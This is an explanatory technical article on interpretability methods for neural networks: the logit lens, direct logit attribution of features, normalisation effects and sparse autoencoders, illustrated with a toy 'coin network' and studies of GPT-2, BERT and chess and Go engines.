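# Logit-lens projections, heatmaps and compass plots for reading features in small networks

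## Features, outputs and small networks

The logit lens, output heatmaps and compass plots are methods for studying the inside of a neural network through its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a board position or a piece of text, into lists of numbers, and turns the last of those lists into one score per possible output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, search those internal lists for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Korean" or "there is a wall above". They can learn what a feature does by measuring which output scores it raises and which it lowers. The logit lens measures this by multiplying an internal list of numbers by the network's output weights, and heatmaps and compass plots display the result.

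The coin network illustrates the arithmetic with two hidden numbers and three outputs. It takes a small board as input and gives the probabilities of moving left, up and right. It is untrained, and its weights are round numbers chosen to make the sums easy.

### From a hidden vector to probabilities

Suppose the board has a coin on the left. Just before the output step, the coin network holds the hidden vector h = (1.4, 0.2). The output matrix, or unembedding, written W_U, has one column of weights for each move:

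| | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coordinate 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden coordinate 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying h by a column and adding up gives that move's raw score, its logit. Left gets 1.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.8, up gets 1.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.8, and right gets 0.2. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

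P(i) = exp(logit i) / (sum of exp(logit j) over all outputs j)

The result is 0.69 for left, 0.26 for up and 0.05 for right. A language model's final step is the same, except that its output matrix has a column for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, derives this from the training loss. The loss for an answer is minus its logit plus a term that sums over the whole vocabulary. This term is the same for every answer, so subtracting one answer's loss from another's cancels it and leaves only a difference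 of logits. In the coin network, the logit for "left" exceeds the logit for "up" by 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, so "left" is e (about 2.72) times as likely as "up".

Looking at a single logit can therefore be misleading. Adding 1 to the logit for left and 3 to the logit for up, for example, would lower left's probability from 0.69 to 0.27 even though its logit rose. One common remedy is to subtract the mean of all the logits, which is 1.6 here and leaves 1.2, 0.2 and −1.4. Another is to compare the logits for two named outputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments that copy internal activations from one run into another, uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" and compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".

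A comparison between two outputs is also a direction in the hidden space. The column for left minus the column for up is (2, 0) − (1, 2) = (1, −2), and the dot product of h with (1, −2) is the difference of 1. Moving the hidden vector along (1, −2) raises the left output relative to the up output.

### The residual stream

Most of the networks that people study with these methods are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In a transformer each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, the vector that stands for the input, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added:

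h_final = embedding + (layer 1's addition) + … + (last layer's addition)

The coin network has two layers, and its embedding is (1, 1) for every board. Layer 1 adds (0, 6) if there is a coin on the left and nothing otherwise. Layer 2 takes the second coordinate, subtracts 1, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds that amount times (1, −1). With a coin on the left, layer 1 moves the residual stream from (1, 1) to (1, 7). Layer 2 then computes 7 − 1 = 6 and adds (6, −6), so the stream ends at (7, 1).

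Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so the logits are a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues write them out with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head (which moves information between positions in the text) and one for each feed-forward block (also called an MLP, which transforms the vector at a single position). This decomposition is exact for one run once the scaling described below is fixed, but it does not predict what would happen if a component were removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed a component and others compensated, and says a linear attribution will therefore probably overstate the effect of removal. Layers also depend on one another in the coin network, where layer 2 adds nothing if layer 1's (0, 6) is removed.

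### Final normalisation

One step separates (7, 1) from the (1.4, 0.2) that met the output matrix. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole last stage of a transformer as softmax(LN(h_L) W_U), where h_L is the residual stream after the last layer and LN is layer normalisation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation to make training faster and more stable. Applied to the residual stream, it is

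LN(h) = gain × (h − μ) / σ + bias

where μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and gain and bias are learned numbers, one of each per coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and got comparable results in less time:

RMSNorm(h) = gain × h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √(mean of the squared coordinates)

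Llama 2 and other more recent language models use RMSNorm. The coin network also uses it, with every gain set to 1, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would turn any two-dimensional vector with unequal coordinates into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), preserving only which coordinate was larger. RMSNorm keeps the vector's direction. For example, the root mean square of (7, 1) is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5, and dividing by it gives (1.4, 0.2).

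Here is the complete run for both kinds of board:

| Stage | Coin on the left | No coin |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After layer 1 | (1, 7) | (1, 1) |
| After layer 2 | (7, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After RMSNorm | (1.4, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| Logits (left, up, right) | 2.8, 1.8, 0.2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Probabilities (left, up, right) | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |

So the network goes up by default and goes left for a coin.

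Normalisation complicates the sum of contributions because it divides each one by a number that depends on the whole vector. On the coin board, the divisor is 5, so layer 1's (0, 6) becomes (0, 1.2). If other components had added more, the divisor would be larger and the same (0, 6) would shrink further. The scale matters because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the softmax probabilities, although adding a constant does not. Doubling the coin board's logits would raise the probability of left from 0.69 to 0.88.

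Layer normalization causes only limited distortion. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) points out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation and that the gain and bias are also fixed, so an analyst can merge all of them into the neighbouring weight matrix. Only the division varies from input to input, and within a single input it scales every contribution by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change.

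### Features as directions

In the coin network, layer 1 represents "there is a coin on the left" by adding 6 times the vector (0, 1). The vector is the feature's direction, and 6 is the feature's activation, meaning how strongly it is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes representations in general this way. If several features are active at once, the hidden vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its activation. The step from features to hidden vector has to be linear, but the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input.

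A direction need not line up with a single coordinate. In theory, you could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the network's behaviour, so individual coordinates should have no special meaning. Real transformers deviate from this. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute the deviation to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

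The idea that features are directions is a working hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more loosely as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal role in its expression. They cite successes for the linear hypothesis, such as steering a model's behaviour by adding a single vector, and counterexamples in which a concept occupies a curved or multidimensional shape. They treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Even a direction that steers behaviour may be only one of several places where the network represents the concept.

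### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest candidates for features are neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward block. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

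The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions can be perpendicular in two dimensions, so a third feature must overlap with the others, and whenever it is active the others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. A nonlinear step can also filter out small amounts of interference. The 2022 toy models trained under these conditions do represent extra features, for example five in two dimensions. Each neuron then responds to several unrelated features.

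Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on–off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the four, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron that is harder to interpret therefore gives the lower loss, even without superposition.

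### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units, the directions have to come from somewhere else. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on recorded activations of the network they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

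x ≈ b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a decoder vector, the direction that one SAE feature adds when it is active. There are usually many more decoder vectors than x has coordinates. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero on any given input. Decoder vectors normally have length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could shrink its activations and lengthen its decoder vectors to match, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

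As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the SAE's activations. Suppose an SAE for the coin network has learned the offset (1, 1) and the decoder vector (0, 1) for the residual stream after layer 1. Its activation on a coin board should be 6, but the value that minimises (6 − f)² + λf is 6 − λ/2, which is a little lower. Several newer SAE designs exist largely to avoid this shrinkage.

Training an SAE produces candidate directions but does not guarantee that the original network uses them. According to the same survey, many extracted features may have no causal role.

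### What switches a feature on, and what it does

To find which inputs activate a candidate direction, researchers run many inputs through the network and look at those with the highest activations. Finding how the feature affects the outputs is a separate task, which requires following the decoder vector forward through any remaining layers and through W_U. The logit lens, heatmaps and compass plots are all used to study this effect on outputs.

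Knowing when a feature is active does not tell us how it affects the output, or vice versa. For example, a feature may be active on boards with a coin on the left whether the network collects coins or avoids them. Bricken and colleagues want both answers, and want them to be consistent. They also note that an SAE is trained only on activations, without using a direction's effect on the output. If a feature that is active on Korean text also raises the logits of Korean tokens, the agreement is therefore evidence for interpreting it as a Korean feature, because the SAE was not trained to produce that agreement.

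### Why small networks

A feature's effect on the outputs is much easier to describe in a small network. Three numbers describe a feature's entire direct effect on the coin network's logits, and a maze solver or a player of a simple board game has few enough moves to plot them all. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens or more, so a display usually shows only the few at each extreme.

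The experimenter also often knows what the right answer looks like. For a game, a program can use the written rules to list the legal moves in any position. In the toy models of superposition, the experimenters generated artificial inputs with known features because they had no ground truth for the features of real data. When a reading disagrees with the rules or the known features, the experimenter can see that either the reading is wrong or the network is doing something odd.

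Depth also affects how easily a neuron's effect on the logits can be read. The 2021 framework paper covers transformers with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. It starts with a zero-layer transformer, which applies the output matrix directly to the embedding and so can only predict the next token from the current one. Normalisation aside, each neuron in a network's last or only feed-forward block has a linear effect on the logits. This isn't true of neurons in earlier blocks, because later blocks respond to their output.

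Small networks are convenient to study, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes it as "very unclear" what would generalise from its networks to real ones. A method that works on a network with three outputs and two layers has been tested only on an easy case.

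## The logit lens: projecting a hidden state onto the outputs

The coin network applies its output matrix once, to the normalised vector that leaves its last layer. But the vectors at earlier depths also have two coordinates, so the same normalisation and the same matrix work on them too. The logit lens is this early use of the output step. For the residual stream h_l after layer l, it is

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

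Here norm is the network's own final normalisation. The method needs no training, because every part of the formula already exists in the network.

Some definitions omit the normalisation. Barez and colleagues, for example, write the lens logits as W_U times h_l. In the coin network, this doesn't change the ranking of the moves, but it changes their probabilities a lot. With a coin on the left, the stream after layer 1 is (1, 7), and the raw logits for left, up and right are 2, 15 and 7, so the probability of "up" is above 0.999. With RMSNorm, it is 0.78. In a trained network, where the gains differ between coordinates, omitting the normalisation can also change which output ranks first.

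### Setting the later layers to zero

The formula follows from the way a transformer adds things up. If F_k is what layer k adds, and the network has L layers, the final state is the current state plus everything still to come:

h_final = h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L

The network's real output is softmax(W_U · norm(h_final)). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens from this expression by setting everything the later layers add to h_l to zero. The lens reading is therefore what the network would output if you deleted the later layers but kept the final normalisation and output matrix. After the last layer, the reading is the real output.

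Replacing the later layers' contribution with zero is somewhat arbitrary, as Belrose and colleagues point out. That contribution may be far from zero on average, and the output step may depend on it as if it were a constant. Deleting those layers then gives the output step a vector unlike any it received in training.

Using the average instead of zero does not always help. Suppose half of all boards have a coin. Layer 2 of the coin network adds (6, −6) on those boards and nothing on the others, an average of (3, −3). Adding this average to the stream after layer 1 gives (4, 4) on a coin board, with up as the leading move, and (4, −2) on an empty board, with left as the leading move. The network does the opposite in both cases.

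### The coin network at three depths

Here are the lens readings for a board with a coin on the left, with moves in the order left, up, right:

| Depth | Residual stream | After RMSNorm | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.4, 3.0, 1.4 | 0.06, 0.78, 0.16 |
| After layer 2 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 2.8, 1.8, 0.2 | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 |

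The leading move is up at the first two depths and left at the last. The embedding is the same for every board, so its reading is just the network's default.

In the middle row, the probability of left falls from 0.24 to 0.06, even though layer 1 detects the coin that makes the network go left. The probability falls because layer 1 records the coin along (0, 1), and the second coordinate has a weight of 2 for up and 0 for left. Layer 2 then moves the value 6 from the second coordinate to the first, where left has the largest weight. Someone who saw only the readings might conclude that the network detects the coin in layer 2.

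### The first experiments on GPT-2

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method and its name in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. OpenAI released this language model in 2019. Its largest version has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input and applied the lens at many depths for each token position.

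The readings made sense well before the last layer. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, though some positions skipped a phase. The text "GPT-3, an aut" should continue with "oregressive", but the top token was "oreceptor" for some layers before the correct one replaced it. After "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million", but the final prediction was a comma. The actual next word was "billion". At most positions, the final top token already ranked high by the middle layers.

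nostalgebraist also compared the readings with the input. At each position GPT-2 receives one token and has to predict the next, so one might expect early readings to look like the input, late ones to look like the output, and a gradual change between them. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its output step, so the embedding does read as the input token. But after a single layer, the reading was already closer to the final output than to the input. The measure was KL divergence, which scores how much one probability distribution departs from another. The post's first conclusion was that the network discards its input almost at once.

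An addendum softened this. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance, because it depends on which distribution comes first and doesn't add up along a path as lengths do. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller when measured against the input instead of the output. Input tokens also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

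One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readings only in the very last layers. At the first "plasma", the later layers preserved the input token unusually well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but gave the counterexample of "G" and "PT", which faded even though they also appeared for the first time in the GPT-3 abstract.

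In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on other models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL. The plain lens failed on GPT-Neo, so the notebook introduced a variant that keeps the last layer and deletes only the ones between:

softmax(W_U · norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)))

Applied after layer 1 of the coin network, this variant is the same as running the whole network. According to a comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, the notebook reports that the lens works on GPT-Neo once the final block is included, but Belrose and colleagues call the variant only partially successful.

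*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented much the same technique a few months before the 2020 post. It applied the output layer of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words, to all of BERT's hidden layers. In most of the models tested, the intermediate layers reproduced the input tokens with more than 80% accuracy. BERT's correct output at a visible word is that word, whereas GPT-2 has to predict the next one, so this finding doesn't contradict the apparently opposite GPT-2 result.

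### Which networks allow it

The output matrix can multiply an intermediate vector only if the vector has the right length. All the hidden states in a transformer have the same shape (*The Latin Substrate*, 2026), so this is automatic. In a plain fully connected network with hidden layers of 64, 16 and 2 units and three outputs, the output matrix has two weights per output, so it cannot multiply a vector of 64 numbers. Plain convolutional networks whose layers change in size have the same problem. In such networks, only the last hidden layer can be projected, and the result is the ordinary output.

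The logit lens needs skip connections as well as equal widths. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives the layers a shared space. In a plain network, each layer computes a new vector from the previous one, so coordinate 1 of one layer has no particular connection with coordinate 1 of the next, even if the widths are equal. The derivation also depends on skip connections, because they leave h_l in place when the later updates are removed. In a plain network, setting a later layer's output to zero would leave only a vector of zeros.

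Image classifiers show how the two conditions combine. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues studied residual networks, which are convolutional networks with skip connections. One had 54 blocks in three stages, with 16, 32 and 64 filters, and an extra convolution between stages to change the size. They attached the classifier after individual blocks, but only in the last stage, after the final change of size. Accuracy rose gradually from block to block. In a residual network of constant size, the classifier can be attached after any block. Leela Zero, a Go-playing program, is one such network, with 40 residual blocks of 256 channels each. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) describes reading it with a technique similar to the logit lens. The channels kept interpretable meanings across layers.

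Skip connections encourage layers to share a coordinate system but don't force them to. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. In the coin network, layer 1 could similarly swap the two coordinates after adding its (0, 6), and layer 2 could swap them back before its usual computation. Every board would still get the same output, but the stream after layer 1 would be (7, 1), and the lens reading there would change from up at 0.78 to left at 0.69.

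According to nostalgebraist, a trained network would avoid this for two reasons. A skip connection makes it easy for a layer to leave the vector unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that the network will avoid it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to line up with W_U, and that earlier ones can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Kao and colleagues found that the early layers of BERT-large reproduced the input much less accurately than those of BERT-base, although both models have skip connections and layer normalisation.

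There is some evidence that output directions are preserved through the layers. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model. At the last token, they added the output direction of a chosen word, scaled to the length of the vector already there. Starting from a layer between 6 and 8, depending on the task, this made the word the top prediction in at least 90% of cases. But this is a large edit, and it doesn't show that the model's own early layers write along those directions.

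The lens also depends on where the model normalises the stream. Most current language models normalise only the copy of the stream that each layer reads, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. The original transformer and the chess engine Leela Chess Zero normalise the stream itself after every addition. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the lens to this design by setting the later attention and feed-forward outputs to zero and keeping the later normalisations without their learned biases. Leela also computes its move from the vectors of all 64 squares together, so they passed all 64 through the output step.

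### Present, stopped here, or used

Suppose "Paris" is the top token in a logit-lens reading at layer 20. A reader might conclude that information about Paris is present at that layer, that the model would answer "Paris" if it stopped there, or that the model uses "Paris" to reach its final answer. The second conclusion follows from the formula, because the logit lens computes the output with later updates set to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise describes the reading as the prediction if nothing more is added to the residual stream.

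Sandmann and colleagues read move choices from each depth of Leela and played the resulting policies against one another. The policy read from the input had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of 351. The rating was 1,030 after the ninth of 15 layers, 1,670 one layer before the end, and 2,268 for the full network. The intermediate readings are therefore usable but weak chess policies.

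An intermediate layer's answer can differ from the network's final one, and is sometimes right when the final one is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose another move. In some of these puzzles, the winning move was an immediate checkmate. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found a similar pattern in Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft language model. They gave it short family stories and asked how two people were related. On stories that required ten steps, intermediate readings were right up to 50% of the time, while the final output was right only 10% of the time. They suspect that this is partly an effect of the prompt format, because the top token at the end was often a blank to fill in. They used the plain lens rather than a trained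 one to see how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for non-experts, describes the lens as showing what information is present in an activation, not what the model will say or what it uses. A difference in the reading does show that information is present. The reading is computed from h_l alone, so if it differs between two inputs, h_l must differ too, though the converse does not follow.

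However, information can be present without appearing among the leading outputs, as Lincroft and colleagues note. In the coin network after layer 1, the leading move is up whether or not there is a coin. GPT-2 must have kept some record of "plasma" to copy it, although the word ranked low at the copying position until the end. Part of the problem is that people look only at the top of the list. Turning 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits can preserve almost all the information, but the top five tokens are a small part of the result.

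The usual way to test whether a layer contains some information is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced this method. The probe learns its own weights, so the information doesn't have to be in the output matrix's format. In the coin network, a probe that checks whether the second coordinate exceeds 4 would identify every coin board after layer 1.

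A logit-lens reading does not show whether the network uses the tokens that score highly. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, suggest that these tokens are candidates for the model's output, but they also warn that the evidence is correlational. The lens is an intervention of a kind because it removes all the later layers together, but it leaves the token's representation unchanged. Testing whether the network uses the token requires changing that representation and letting the later layers run.

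Zahedi and colleagues studied questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They read the stream with the Jacobian lens, a corrected version of the logit lens, and found "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the final position, just before the answer "Austin". Replacing the state or country with another at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases. Edits at the final position showed that the model did not use the state or country there, even though it was just as readable.

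The opposite happens in the coin network. The logit-lens reading after layer 1 gives the move "left" almost no probability, but removing what layer 1 adds changes the final move from left to up.

Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model. To see whether gender stereotypes appear in the intermediate layers, one student gave the model the pairs man–woman, king–queen and actor–actress, followed by "pilot" and a gap. "Steward" ranked highly at several layers, but the final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". By the formula, a shortened version of the model would have ranked "steward" highly too. These rankings cannot show whether the full model relied on a stereotype to reach "co", and the student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from them.

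## What a single feature writes directly to the outputs

The logit lens puts the whole residual stream through the output step. Because the stream is a sum, the same step also works on one term of it. Suppose a feature has activation f and decoder vector d, so that it adds f × d to the stream. Its direct effect on the logits is

direct effect = f × (W_U · d) / s

Here s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream on that input, and the output matrix W_U already includes any learned gains. The product W_U · d has one entry per output, and these entries are the feature's logit weights. They depend only on d and W_U, so they are the same for every input. The direct effect leaves out anything the feature changes in later layers.

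Layer 2 of the coin network adds 6 × (1, −1) when there is a coin on the left. Call (1, −1) the go-left feature. Its logit weight for left is 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 2. For up it is 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1, and for right it is also −1. The activation is 6 and the scale is 5, so the direct effects are 2.4, −1.2 and −1.2. Doing the same for the other two terms of the stream accounts for all of the logits:

| Contribution on a coin board | Left | Up | Right |
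|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, coin feature: 6 × (0, 1) | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Layer 2, go-left feature: 6 × (1, −1) | 2.4 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The coin feature adds nothing to left because it affects that move only through layer 2.

The go-left feature raises the left logit by 3.6 relative to the up logit, which multiplies the odds of left over up by e^3.6, or about 37. Because contributions add in the logits, their effects on the odds multiply. At half the activation and the same scale, the factor would be only about 6, so weak activations change the odds much less than their size suggests.

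### Choosing the zero point

The coin feature's logit weights for left, up and right are 0, 2 and 1. These suggest that the feature raises the logits for up and right and doesn't change the logit for left. Subtracting the mean gives −1, 1 and 0, which makes the feature seem to lower the logit for left. Both sets of weights produce the same probabilities.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) centres the logits on zero at each position for this reason. Bricken and colleagues instead shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. With a large vocabulary, a few very large weights barely move the median. Either way, a negative weight means only that the feature adds less to that output than to a typical one.

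### Normalisation and vector length

The scale s doesn't affect which outputs a feature raises most, but changing the feature can change s. Removing the go-left feature takes the stream from (7, 1) to (1, 7). Both have a root mean square of 5, so the direct effect exactly equals the change in the logits. Halving the feature takes the stream to (4, 4), whose root mean square is 4. With s fixed at 5, the formula predicts logits of 1.6, 2.4 and 0.8. The actual logits are 2, 3 and 1, so the formula gets the order right but makes the gaps too small.

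An analyst who works from the weights alone has no input and therefore no s. One solution is to apply the final normalisation to the decoder vector itself, which treats the feature as if it were the entire stream. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) both do this. If the normalisation has a learned bias, the bias adds the same list of logits to every feature's reading.

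Liu and Deng acknowledge that this is an approximation and check whether it changes how features rank. Across 128 attention heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlation between normalised and unnormalised scores was between 0.88 and 0.99, depending on the layer and the kind of score. That is reassuring, though the scores measured how features take part in attention, not how they affect the output tokens.

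Normalising a decoder vector also erases its length, which matters when comparing features. The go-left feature could be written as 3 × (2, −2) instead of 6 × (1, −1). The logit weights would double, the activation would halve, and the effect would stay the same. SAE decoder vectors normally have length one, which makes their weights comparable, but neurons' output vectors vary in length. Even between SAE features, the one with the larger weights may have the smaller effect if its activations are low.

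Comparing logit weights between models is even riskier. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes them for Gemma-2-2B, which limits the size of its final logits with a "softcap". The paper therefore uses only the shape of each feature's list of weights, such as how much of the total weight falls on a few tokens, and doesn't compare absolute sizes between model families.

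### Outputs with long weight vectors

Some outputs rank near the top of many features' lists because their columns in the output matrix are long. Suppose the coin network had a fourth output, "pass", with the column (−3, −6). On a coin board its logit would be −5.4 and its probability about 0.0002. But the go-left feature has a logit weight of 3 for pass and only 2 for left, so pass would head its list. The feature does raise pass from −9 to −5.4, but this makes no practical difference because the rest of the stream keeps pass far below the other moves.

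*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2, tokens that the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer unembedding columns. One remedy is to leave such tokens out, as Bricken and colleagues do with extremely rare and unused tokens in their plots. The 2026 study instead subtracts the average column from each column, then divides the result by its length. The subtraction is needed because adding the same vector to every column would change the columns' lengths without changing any probability.

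For the go-left feature, this makes left the highest output again, at 0.59 compared with 0.37 for pass. But these numbers now measure how well two directions line up instead of the change in a logit.

### Logit weights in a one-layer transformer

The direct effect is closest to the full effect when nothing but the output step follows the feature. This is why the one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* is such a good test case. Its single MLP has 512 neurons, and the SAE's features are directions in the space of those neurons' activations. A feature's vector therefore has to pass through the MLP's own output weights, W_down, before it reaches the residual stream:

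logit weights = d · W_down · π · L · W_U

The matrix π subtracts the mean, as layer normalisation does, and the diagonal matrix L approximates the scaling step. Since no later layer can change the feature's effect on the outputs, L is the only approximation.

One feature is active on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. A histogram of its logit weights has a large peak at zero and a small, separate one far to the right. The small peak consists of Arabic characters and the partial characters the model uses to spell them.

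Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which such weights could overstate a feature's effect. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations. The feature might be active only where other features make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely, as with "pass" above. Or the approximation of the normalisation might be poor. To check, they set the feature to zero on real text and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and only predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts improved. They also fixed features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretations of those features.

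*Towards Monosemanticity* tests more generally whether the logit weights make sense. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was given a description of a feature based on when it is active, and had to judge whether a given token was among those the feature raises most. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. So the inputs and outputs agree more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

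Most of a feature's logit weights may be noise. A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, also has an Arabic feature, and the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91. Both features give Arabic tokens high logit weights, but their weights in the large central peak are mostly unrelated. "Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that this central part is interference. The network might do better with zeros there, but superposition forces the feature to overlap with others.

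### A list from GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, shows the ten outputs at each end of a feature's list. Feature 4404 in one of its SAEs for GPT-2 small has these:

| Highest outputs | Logit weight | Lowest outputs | Logit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| outheast | 1.64 | Turing | −0.92 |
| east (with a space before it) | 1.64 | ©¶æ | −0.79 |
| southeast | 1.61 | rob | −0.74 |
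| south | 1.61 | testim | −0.71 |
| southwest | 1.59 | scrut | −0.71 |
| outhern | 1.59 | papers | −0.68 |
| north | 1.55 | advertisement | −0.67 |
| west | 1.55 | Lego | −0.66 |
| east (no space) | 1.52 | LEGO | −0.66 |
| Northeast | 1.52 | CASE | −0.65 |

The ten highest outputs are all direction words or pieces of them. The pieces "outheast" and "outhern" presumably follow a capital S that is a separate token. The feature is active on 0.258% of tokens, and its automatic label is "geographical locations and directions".

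The top ten weights are also very close together. At an activation of 1, and ignoring the normalisation scale, the feature multiplies the odds of "southeast" over "north" by e^0.06, or about 1.06, and the odds of "southeast" over "Turing" by about 13. So the feature directly makes a direction word likely, but something else has to determine which one.

The negative end has no such theme, and its tokens are not evidence that the feature is partly about Alan Turing or toy bricks. The feature does lower "Turing" relative to most other tokens by the direct route. But the model probably already gives "Turing" a low probability where a compass direction fits, so lowering it further changes little. The negative weights are also smaller in magnitude than those at the top, and they may be the same kind of interference as in the one-layer model.

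*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a study of features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, reports that the negative end of a feature's logit weights is often uninterpretable. One exception is a feature that raises titles such as "Mr" and some men's names, and whose ten lowest outputs are mostly related to women. The post also describes a group of features whose logit weights skew negative, and suggests that they may work mainly by suppressing sets of tokens.

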